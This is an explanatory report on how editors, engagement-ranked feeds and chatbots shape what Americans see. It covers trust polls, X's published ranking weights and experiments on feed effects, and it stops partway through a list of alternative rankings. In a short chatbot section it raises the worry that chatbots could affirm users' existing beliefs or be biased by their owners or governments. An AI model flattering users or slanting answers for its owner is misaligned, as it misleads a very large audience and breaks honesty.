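# Social media, algorithmic feeds and the hope that AI can restore public trust and shared facts

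## Background: who has decided what the public sees

Most people learn about wars, elections and court rulings from accounts that someone else has selected, and the method of selection affects what they believe and whom they trust. In the broadcast era, editors at a handful of organizations chose the news. On social media, algorithms (here, software that scores and ranks posts) choose what each user sees from what other users have posted. A chatbot composes an answer when a person asks for one. All three methods are now in use, and reporters still supply much of the information in feeds and chatbots' answers.

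### Editors and three networks

*That's the Way It Is*, Charles Ponce de Leon's history of American television news, explains why the business began with room for very few firms. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, licensed stations to use a limited number of frequencies, and from 1948 to 1952 it issued no new licences. When that freeze began, 80% of the markets with television had only one or two licensed stations, and these had good reason to sign up with NBC or CBS. ABC trailed for much of the 1950s, and a fourth network, DuMont, closed in 1955. Advertisers preferred entertainment, but news stayed on the air partly because it brought the networks prestige and partly because stations had to show the FCC that some of their programmes served the public interest.

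In *Pro-social media*, an essay on AI and shared facts, Dylan Matthews cites figures from the same book to show how concentrated the audience became. According to research by the ratings company Nielsen, 90% of the televisions in use at the dinner hour in the mid-1960s showed one of the three network newscasts. By the mid-1970s, the figure had fallen to 75%. The newscasts also resembled one another. Matthews argues that a channel gains very little from being different when it has two competitors rather than dozens.

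The networks drew mostly on official sources: politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organizations. Other people, and opinions outside a fairly narrow range, seldom got a hearing. Supporters of the civil rights movement ran into this limit even inside the networks. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later a broadcaster could say the same things without trouble, because the mood of the country and of the newsrooms had changed, though the case against segregation was no stronger. Matthews points out that moments like the night the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite came out against the Vietnam War were rare, though admirers of the period often recall that one.

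### Feeds

Social media ended the shortage of channels, because anyone with an account can publish at almost no cost. Attention is now scarce, and platforms allocate it by ranking posts. Many use engagement-based ranking, which orders each user's feed by how likely a post is to draw likes, replies, reposts or viewing time from that user. As a result, Lee Rainie writes in *Networked Trust & the Future of Media* (2022), people who live in the same building or work in the same office no longer share the same information. Rainie also cites a survey in which 73% of Americans said that supporters of the two parties do not operate in a shared reality. The survey measured people's impressions, so it doesn't show how much their information actually differs.

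The companies that run the feeds also decide what users may post, and their rules have changed greatly. Ethan Zuckerman's *Civic Information Architecture* (2026) traces the changes in the United States. In 2020, platforms began to remove claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the advice of public health organizations. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, most major platforms removed Donald Trump's accounts, either temporarily or permanently. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, later renamed it X, and ended its policy against misleading statements about election results. TikTok's US business passed to a mostly American group of owners in January 2026. A new owner can change the rules for every user at once, even though nobody at these companies picks the day's stories as a newscast's editor did.

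Over the same years, the newsrooms that produce original reporting shrank. US newspapers employed more than 365,000 people in 2005 and fewer than 100,000 in 2023, while companies such as Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, took a large share of online advertising. Newspapers matter more than their readership suggests. According to a 2019 Duke University study cited by Zuckerman, they produced almost half of all originally reported stories.

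### Chatbots

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in billions of passages. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuations more likely. The finished model can reproduce much of what was in its training text, including facts, writing styles, and common opinions and mistakes.

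Post-training is the later stage, in which the developer shapes how the model answers. People, or other AI models following written rules, compare possible answers and mark the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. It is mostly at this stage that the developer decides what tone the model takes, which requests it refuses and how it handles disputed political questions. These are editorial decisions, even though the people who make them never see the individual answers that result.

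A chatbot is an LLM that the public uses through a text box, usually with hidden standing instructions from the company. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. xAI is Musk's company, and users can question Grok directly on X. Many chatbots can search the web and write their answers from the pages they retrieve.

Unlike a feed, which delivers other people's posts unasked, a chatbot writes new text and does so only in reply to a question. It also behaves in much the same way for everybody until a user supplies some context, which is the property that interests Matthews. Few Americans treat chatbots as a main source of news so far. In May 2026, 7% said they rely on AI tools for news a great deal or a fair amount, according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). But many see AI summaries at the top of a page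 of search results. Zuckerman cites a 2025 study of 900 volunteers' browsing, in which only 8% of those who came across an AI summary went on to click one of the search results, while about three times as many ended their browsing session.

Since early 2026, several writers have expressed the hope that chatbots will bring people's views of the world closer together, because most people who ask the same question get a similar answer, and that answer tends to follow expert opinion. The main worry is that the same systems could mislead a very large audience. A chatbot can affirm a user's existing beliefs, and the company that owns it, or a government with power over that company, can bias its answers for everyone at once.

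### Four things that "restoring trust and shared facts" can mean

The phrase covers at least four outcomes, and researchers measure them in different ways:

- More accurate beliefs. People believe more true things and fewer false ones. Researchers usually test this by asking people to judge statements that have a known answer.
- Less affective polarization. People feel less dislike and distrust towards those who support the other political side, whatever they think of its policies. A common survey method is to ask for a rating of each side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).
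- More trust in institutions, such as the press, the courts, science or government. Pollsters ask about this directly.
- More people seeing the same information. Nielsen's 90% is a measure of this, and it would have been just as high if the newscasts had been wrong every night.

Public trust and agreement can move in the opposite direction from accuracy. Suppose a town's tap water is contaminated, and half the residents believe that it is while the other half believe that it is clean. The water company misreads its own test and announces that the water is clean, the local paper prints the announcement, and everybody accepts it. The residents now share the same information, stop quarrelling and trust the company more, but half of them have exchanged a true belief for a false one. If an outside laboratory then publishes the correct result, the residents' beliefs become accurate and their trust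 in the company falls, as it should.

### How much people trust the news, social media and AI companies

The table gives recent US figures with the poll wording for each. The 2025 result on the mass media is from Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.*, and Sara Fischer (2026) reported the next result in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* covers news organizations and social media sites. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a full list of questions and answers, is the source for technology companies. The AI results come from a poll by Gallup and Bentley University and another in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

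| What the pollster asked about | Answers counted | 2025 | 2026 | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mass media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly" | "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | 28% | 33% | Gallup |
| Trust in the information people get from national news organizations | "a lot" or "some" | 56% | 62% | Pew Research Center |
| The same, for local news organizations | "a lot" or "some" | 70% | 75% | Pew Research Center |
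| The same, for social media sites | "a lot" or "some" | 37% | 38% | Pew Research Center |
| Confidence in large technology companies | "a great deal" or "quite a lot" | 24% | 20% | Gallup |
| Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | "a lot" or "some" | 31% | 27% | Gallup |
| Confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | "not too much" or none | 59% (in 2024) | 59% | Pew Research Center |

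Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from wording. Gallup asks about the media as a whole and sets a high bar for trust. Pew asks about the information people get themselves, which may bring to mind the outlets they already use, and it counts "some" trust as trust. Rainie notes that people who say they have no confidence in the news media in general often name particular outlets they trust. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, asked a third question and got a still lower figure, with 25% of Americans trusting the news most of the time, according to the trade site FTVLive's *Trust in Journalism Continues to Decline*. So "a quarter of Americans trust the news" and "most Americans trust the news" are both defensible summaries of 2026, depending on the question asked.

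Trust in news rose between 2025 and 2026 in both Gallup's and Pew's surveys of Americans. Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* reported that Gallup's 2025 poll sampled 1,000 people, with a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points, so its increase alone might be partly due to chance. But Pew found a similar rise among 5,193 people, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. In Gallup's poll, the increase came from Republicans, whose trust rose from 8% to 22%, while Democrats' slipped from 51% to 50%. Slow changes in how people get their news are unlikely to explain such a large jump in one year. Other countries have not shared the recovery. University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets put overall trust in news at 37%, the lowest it has recorded, with declines in 29 of the markets.

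Americans' trust in information on social media sites started lower but has not collapsed. Pew found that 34% had at least some trust in it in 2016 (among internet users only) and 38% in 2026. The share is 52% among adults under 30 and 25% among those 65 and older. Americans view the companies less favorably than the content. Christopher St. Aubin (2026) reports in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* that about seven in ten Americans say social media firms have too much power in politics, and 55% say the same of news outlets. Confidence in large technology companies has dropped from 32% in 2020, when Gallup first asked, to 20%.

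The AI figures support the hope least, because the companies that would supply the shared answers start with little public trust. Overall distrust in Pew's surveys was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Gallup's question is less directly relevant because it covers all businesses that use AI, not only chatbot developers. Opinion of the technology itself is little better. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trust AI to "make unbiased decisions", 32% chose "a great deal" or "a fair amount" and 56% chose "not much" or "not at all".

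Trust in news was falling long before social media feeds existed. In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans told Gallup they trusted the mass media. That share was 53% when Gallup next asked, in 1997, and 44% in 2004, the year Facebook started as a site for Harvard students. Gallup also asks a separate question about confidence in institutions. Confidence in newspapers fell from 51% in 1979 to 30% in 2004 and 17% in 2026, so about three-fifths of the fall came before social media had a mass audience. Confidence in television news fell from 46% in 1993 to 30% in 2004 and 14% in 2026, so half of that fall came by 2004.

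Social media cannot have caused the earlier part of that decline, though it may have contributed to the later part. Confidence in other institutions has fallen too. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) reports that confidence in 12 of the 14 institutions the company has rated every year since 1993, including the Supreme Court, the public schools and organized religion, is at or near its lowest point. Gallup links the long decline to recessions, the Iraq War, clergy abuse scandals and growing political polarization, among other things. It adds that Americans' confidence now varies with which party holds power.

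## How feeds rank posts and what they amplify

Large platforms have a commercial reason to rank posts by engagement. As ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, nearly all their revenue comes from advertising, so they need people to keep looking. Researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. A ranking "amplifies" a kind of post if users see more of it than they would in the chronological feed.

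### From thousands of posts to one feed

X's main feed, For You, is a convenient example because X has published code for each step. The details below come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the version of the code released in August 2026.

1. Gathering candidates. When a user opens the app, the software collects a few thousand posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts fit the user's past behaviour.
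2. Predicting reactions. For each post, a model estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, mute its author, report it and so on. X's model makes about sixty such predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking.
3. Scoring. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. Adjusting and filtering. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%, so that one person doesn't fill the feed. Posts from strangers keep 75%. The best 50 posts then go through checks for spam and rule-breaking, and 35 appear. These checks are stricter for strangers' posts, so a post can reach its author's followers and nobody else.
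5. Learning. The user's next likes, replies and pauses feed into later predictions. Someone who argues under several posts about immigration will probably get more posts about immigration.

The third step follows a short formula:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The model supplies the probabilities, and the company sets the weights. The table applies the formula to two posts, with invented numbers.

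| Action | Weight | Probability, calm post | Contribution, calm post | Probability, angry post | Contribution, angry post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Repost | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Score | | | 0.12 | | 0.47 |

The angry post ranks far higher, even though the user is less likely to like it. Almost all of its lead comes from replies. With a reply weight of zero, both posts would score 0.07. The formula has no term for why someone replies, so an insult counts as much as a thank-you. A company can correct for this by giving unwelcome reactions a negative weight. If a report had a weight of −200 and this user had a 0.2% chance of reporting the angry post, the post would lose 0.4 points and fall below the calm one.

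### What X has published

Twitter, as X was then called, first released its ranking code in March 2023. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, quotes an early reading of the weights in which a like counted as half a repost, a reply as 27 reposts, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as 75. The company soon revised the file, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Negative feedback, such as marking a tweet "not interested", also had a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes this as a benefit because it let users teach the system what to leave out. But the release lacked the trained model and the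 data, so outsiders could not work out what any user would see.

In January 2026, X published a new system that ranks posts with a model of the same design as xAI's Grok instead of hand-written rules, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). In May, X (2026) added a version of the pipeline that outsiders can run from start to finish. A release on 13 August included the weights and filters and made the published code 10 to 15 times as large, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

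In the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20 and a report −234. A reply therefore has ten times the weight of a like, compared with 27 times in the revised 2023 file. JOPR explains that the formula uses the probability that one particular viewer will report a post, not the number of reports the post has received. That probability is usually tiny, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. Some users missed this when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The ten-to-one ratio similarly overstates how much replies matter in practice, because people reply to posts much less often than they like posts.

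*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called the reply predictor the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger) in people's feeds. In July 2026 X also gave replies to friends' posts what Bier called a "15x boost". Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, and Bier is the only source for that figure. In the code, the boost adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow the user back, which makes the weight four times as large.

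Reading the code is not enough to determine what a feed amplifies. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that any bias now sits mostly in the trained model. If angry posts drew many replies in the past, the model will predict many replies to angry posts, and they will rank high even if no line of code mentions anger. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X's servers run the published version. The settings keep changing too, and Musk announced two more changes in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Researchers therefore have to collect real feeds and examine what is in them.

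### What researchers found in real feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known audit of Twitter's ranking. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users took part 1,730 times. Each time, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for the user, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then answered questions about all of them in random order. Because each person judged both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results.

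Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Anger appeared in 62% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 52% in the chronological feed. These percentages come from an earlier version of the paper. Ranking made hostility about a fifth more common, but it was already common among the accounts people had chosen to follow. Users also felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, though a reaction to one tweet may not last.

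Tweets from political opponents made up 16% of political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. The share from the user's own side rose less, from 48% to 50%. On this evidence, the popular idea of a "filter bubble", in which an algorithm hides opposing views, poorly describes Twitter's ranking.

Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Across all topics, users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings typically vary). They rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so people can evidently spend time on political posts they would rather not see.

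One obvious remedy would be to rank posts by what people say they want. The researchers simulated this by sorting about twenty tweets for each user according to that user's answers and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side, which users apparently minded less, remained about as common. A modified version, which broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side.

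Milli and colleagues acknowledge limits to their audit. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. The simulated feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which engagement-based ranking had already selected. The audit also compared feeds at only one moment, so it misses slower effects, such as users adapting their posts to the ranking.

Newer research supports this. Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared the feeds of 715 X users in September and October 2024 with the users' answers to a questionnaire on 19 values, including humility and hedonism. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. Replies seem to be the reason, because users mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with but often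 replied to what they opposed. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized influence on the feed. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, which Epstein told 404 Media could be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats argue with it more. The study was observational and predates the July 2026 change to replies, so it may overstate the problem on X today.

Some of the same researchers' methods can also give users more control over what their feeds show. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users weighted the values they wanted to see expressed. The resulting feeds matched their personal values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Epstein warns, however, that such feeds could become echo chambers, much as the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit reduced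 contact with the other side.

The clearest test of cause and effect comes from Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could control the ranking themselves instead of inferring how it worked. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, as Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to posts likely to be toxic. Its users saw less toxicity and outrage than those with the engagement-based feed, and after the election they also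 enjoyed Bluesky more than that group did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the exact figures may not carry over to other platforms.

### Why a chronological feed is hostile too

Engagement-based ranking can only select from what people write, and much of that is already hostile, partly because audiences reward hostility. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. The analysis found that people shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own.

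People who post learn from these rewards. In a 2021 paper, *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady and colleagues used software trained to recognize moral outrage to analyze 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outraged tweets drew more likes and reposts than usual, that user tended to express more outrage the next day. The effect was small, but it could add up over years of daily use. Twice the usual number of likes and reposts went with a 2 to 3% rise in outrage the next day. The researchers also ran experiments on a mock platform where they controlled the likes. Participants again shifted towards whatever earned approval, which makes it more likely that the rewards cause the change. People in ideologically extreme networks posted more outrage to begin with, and feedback affected them less.

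A chronological feed also has likes and reposts, so switching to one would not remove this training. Engagement-based ranking probably strengthens it by showing outraged posts to more people. In the Bluesky experiment, participants with the engagement-based feed did not significantly change how they posted, liked or shared. That is only weak evidence against this effect, because the experiment changed what its 2,000 participants read but did little to change who read their posts, so the rewards for their own outrage stayed much the same.

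The other cause is that the people who post about politics are unusual. In surveys and experiments with more than 8,000 people in the United States and Denmark, Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen (2021) found little support for the common belief that the internet makes otherwise polite people hostile. Those who were hostile in online political discussions mostly said they were hostile face to face too, and many were strongly motivated by status. Their hostility is more visible online, where a rude remark may reach thousands of strangers instead of one dinner table. The study relies heavily on people's reports of their own behaviour, though hostile people had no obvious reason to exaggerate their rudeness offline.

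Petter Törnberg (2025) found a similar imbalance in 2020 and 2024 data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The people who posted most about politics had the greatest affective polarization. Overall social media use had declined as casual users drifted away, while committed partisans kept posting. Even a feed that gives every post an equal chance will show more posts from frequent posters. This helps explain why holding back a small number of extreme users made such a difference in the Bluesky experiment.

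### Simulated platforms without predicted engagement

If users bring so much of the hostility with them, a platform might become polarized even with very simple software. Maik Larooij and Törnberg tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) by building a small artificial network. Its 500 users were LLMs, each with a profile based on respondents to the same voter survey, and they could post, repost and follow one another. The software did not predict what each user would react to, but posts with many reposts were more likely to reach strangers.

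Three familiar problems appeared anyway. Users mostly followed people on their own side, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan users gained more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to a loop between reposting and following. A user reposts something that provokes a reaction, the repost carries it to new people, some of them follow its author, and those follows determine what they see next.

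Of the six design changes tested, none solved all three problems. A purely chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme voices more prominent. Bridging, which favours content rated well by people who usually disagree, weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on fewer accounts. These results suggest that removing engagement-based ranking would not be enough.

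A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, given certain rules and users, but it can't show whether that mechanism is the main cause on X or Facebook, or how large its effect is there. LLMs are also imperfect stand-ins for people because they learned partly from text on real platforms, so they may imitate habits that engagement-based ranking helped to form. Unlike real users, they don't get bored, leave the site or worry about what their colleagues will think.

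Comparison with human behaviour is the best check on a simulation. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 LLM agents to test three ways of increasing engagement with verified news: adding more of it, moving it higher in the feed and attaching a celebrity's name to it. All three increased engagement in the simulation, and moving the news higher worked best. The effects of adding news ran in the same direction as those in a similar study of human users. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people first.

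## What experiments show about the harm to beliefs and trust

A feed can show people more hostile posts without changing what they think. To measure its effect on their views, researchers have to alter the feeds of randomly chosen users and later compare those users with a control group. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,965 active American X users in the summer of 2023.

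### Switching X's ranking on and off

X let its users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues paid each participant to use one of the two, picked at random, for about seven weeks. This amounted to two experiments. About half of the 1,206 participants (24%) who had been using the chronological feed switched ranking on, and about half of the 3,759 (76%) who had been using the ranked feed switched ranking off.

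| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
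| Followed a conservative account (smaller sample) | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on all three opinion questions and ended up about as conservative as people who had used the ranked feed all along. On an index of all questions about policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than people who kept the chronological feed. Switching ranking off moved the index by only 0.017 standard deviations, a difference easily explained by chance, even though three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment. Neither switch had a significant effect on party allegiance or affective polarization.

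Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and political activists also appeared more often in the ranked feed. People who switched ranking on began to follow more conservative activists, and would still have followed them after switching back. In their chronological feeds, conservative accounts' share of posts was now 9 percentage points higher than among people who had never switched. Long-time users of the ranked feed had presumably come to follow such accounts in the same way, and still followed them after turning the ranking off.

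The explanation is plausible but not certain. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and the people who had chosen it were older, more often white and more educated than the rest. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

It is also debatable whether the change in opinion was a harm, since somebody who gives immigration a higher priority has not made a factual mistake. The result is troubling mainly because a company's software shifted political opinion in one direction without users asking for it. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure, and a platform with another owner or audience might push people the other way or not at all. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests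 that deep political identities such as party allegiance may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The ranked feed also cut the share of posts from news organizations from 27% to 11%, which leaves its users with less professional reporting in common.

### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

Until the X experiment, the best-known evidence came from Facebook and Instagram, and most of it suggested no political effect. Meta let outside academics work with its own researchers during the 2020 US election. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not suppress findings. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison,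 judged the work rigorous but said Meta's influence on the agenda had reduced the academics' independence.

In a three-month experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) replaced participants' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Participants then spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Participants' affective polarization, disagreement on issues and knowledge of the election did not detectably change.

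A companion experiment hid every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources. Again, polarization stayed about the same, and so did trust in the media and confidence in political institutions. Iyer notes that hiding reshares may have a drawback, because people without them knew less about recent news in the unweighted results, which were not adjusted to represent all Facebook users.

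*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber idea. The typical American user got about half of their posts from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and only 15% from the other side. Just one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. The experiment lowered the like-minded share from 54% to 36% for three months for a randomly chosen part of 23,377 users. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, and people became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained.

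Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of the eight political attitudes they had chosen in advance. They could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. The three-month intervention therefore had no large effect on these attitudes, though it may have had a very small one.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) went furthest by having people leave the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the site, then paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to do so for one week. Deactivation had almost no effect on affective polarization, views of the election's legitimacy or voter turnout.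 Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but this result missed the threshold the researchers had set. People who left Facebook also knew less general news and possibly believed less of the misinformation circulating online.

Other deactivation studies partly agree. A 2018 experiment found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization but also made people less accurate about politics. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines a test during the 2022 French presidential election with earlier ones. On average, leaving Facebook made people happier by a small amount, 0.05 standard deviations. In France, too, it reduced their knowledge of the news. People evidently learn real news on the platform as well as any falsehoods they pick up there.

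### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that time, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objects that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. The control group therefore saw unusually little misinformation, and readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from it.

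Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, normal ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but only about 22% less. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the dates only partly overlap. A surge in election rumours may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

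Guess and colleagues had already warned in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The criticism applies most to their findings on what people saw. It applies less to their finding that attitudes didn't change, although a comparison with a ranked feed that had unusually little untrustworthy news could have missed some harm from the normal one. The deactivation experiment is mostly unaffected, because Meta restored the accounts on 4 November, just as the drop in untrustworthy news began. The public still doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of the 63 changes. Even when researchers publish their plans in advance, a platform can alter its ranking halfway through an experiment without telling anyone.

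### Moving hostile posts up or down

Independent researchers have since found a way to change feeds without a platform's help, using a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X in the summer of 2024. They used an LLM to check each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

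After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study. Seeing far fewer hostile posts for a week made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing extra ones made them 2.5 points colder. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. *Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, and Northeastern University reports its main result as about 2 points in either direction.

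In short questions inside the feed, participants also reported less anger when they saw fewer hostile posts and more when they saw more, a change of about 5 points out of 100 each way. Sadness changed in the same direction. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Three-quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their use of X, so not many can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

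The estimated effects on warmth were not very precise, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4.1 points for the group shown fewer hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics and asked them to use X daily, so a casual user would probably change less.

One likely reason this experiment changed feelings when Meta's did not is that it reduced hostile content much more. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment lowered the share of uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81%, while Piccardi and colleagues removed 91% of a much more common type of post from the top of the feed. The same reasoning may explain why X's own ranking had no detectable effect on affective polarization in the 2023 experiment. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, hostility was common in both feeds, so people who switched between them still saw plenty of it. Facebook's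 chronological feed is harder to explain this way, because it cut uncivil posts by almost half without any detectable effect. However, it also added political and untrustworthy posts, which may have had the opposite effect.

### Five other rankings, tested for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with a similar extension. From September 2024 to February 2025 it changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers on desktop computers. The researchers held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own:

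- Uprank Bridging raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes, for instance a liberal organization taking a conservative position.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that an LLM expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
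- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings, on topics that suited the user.

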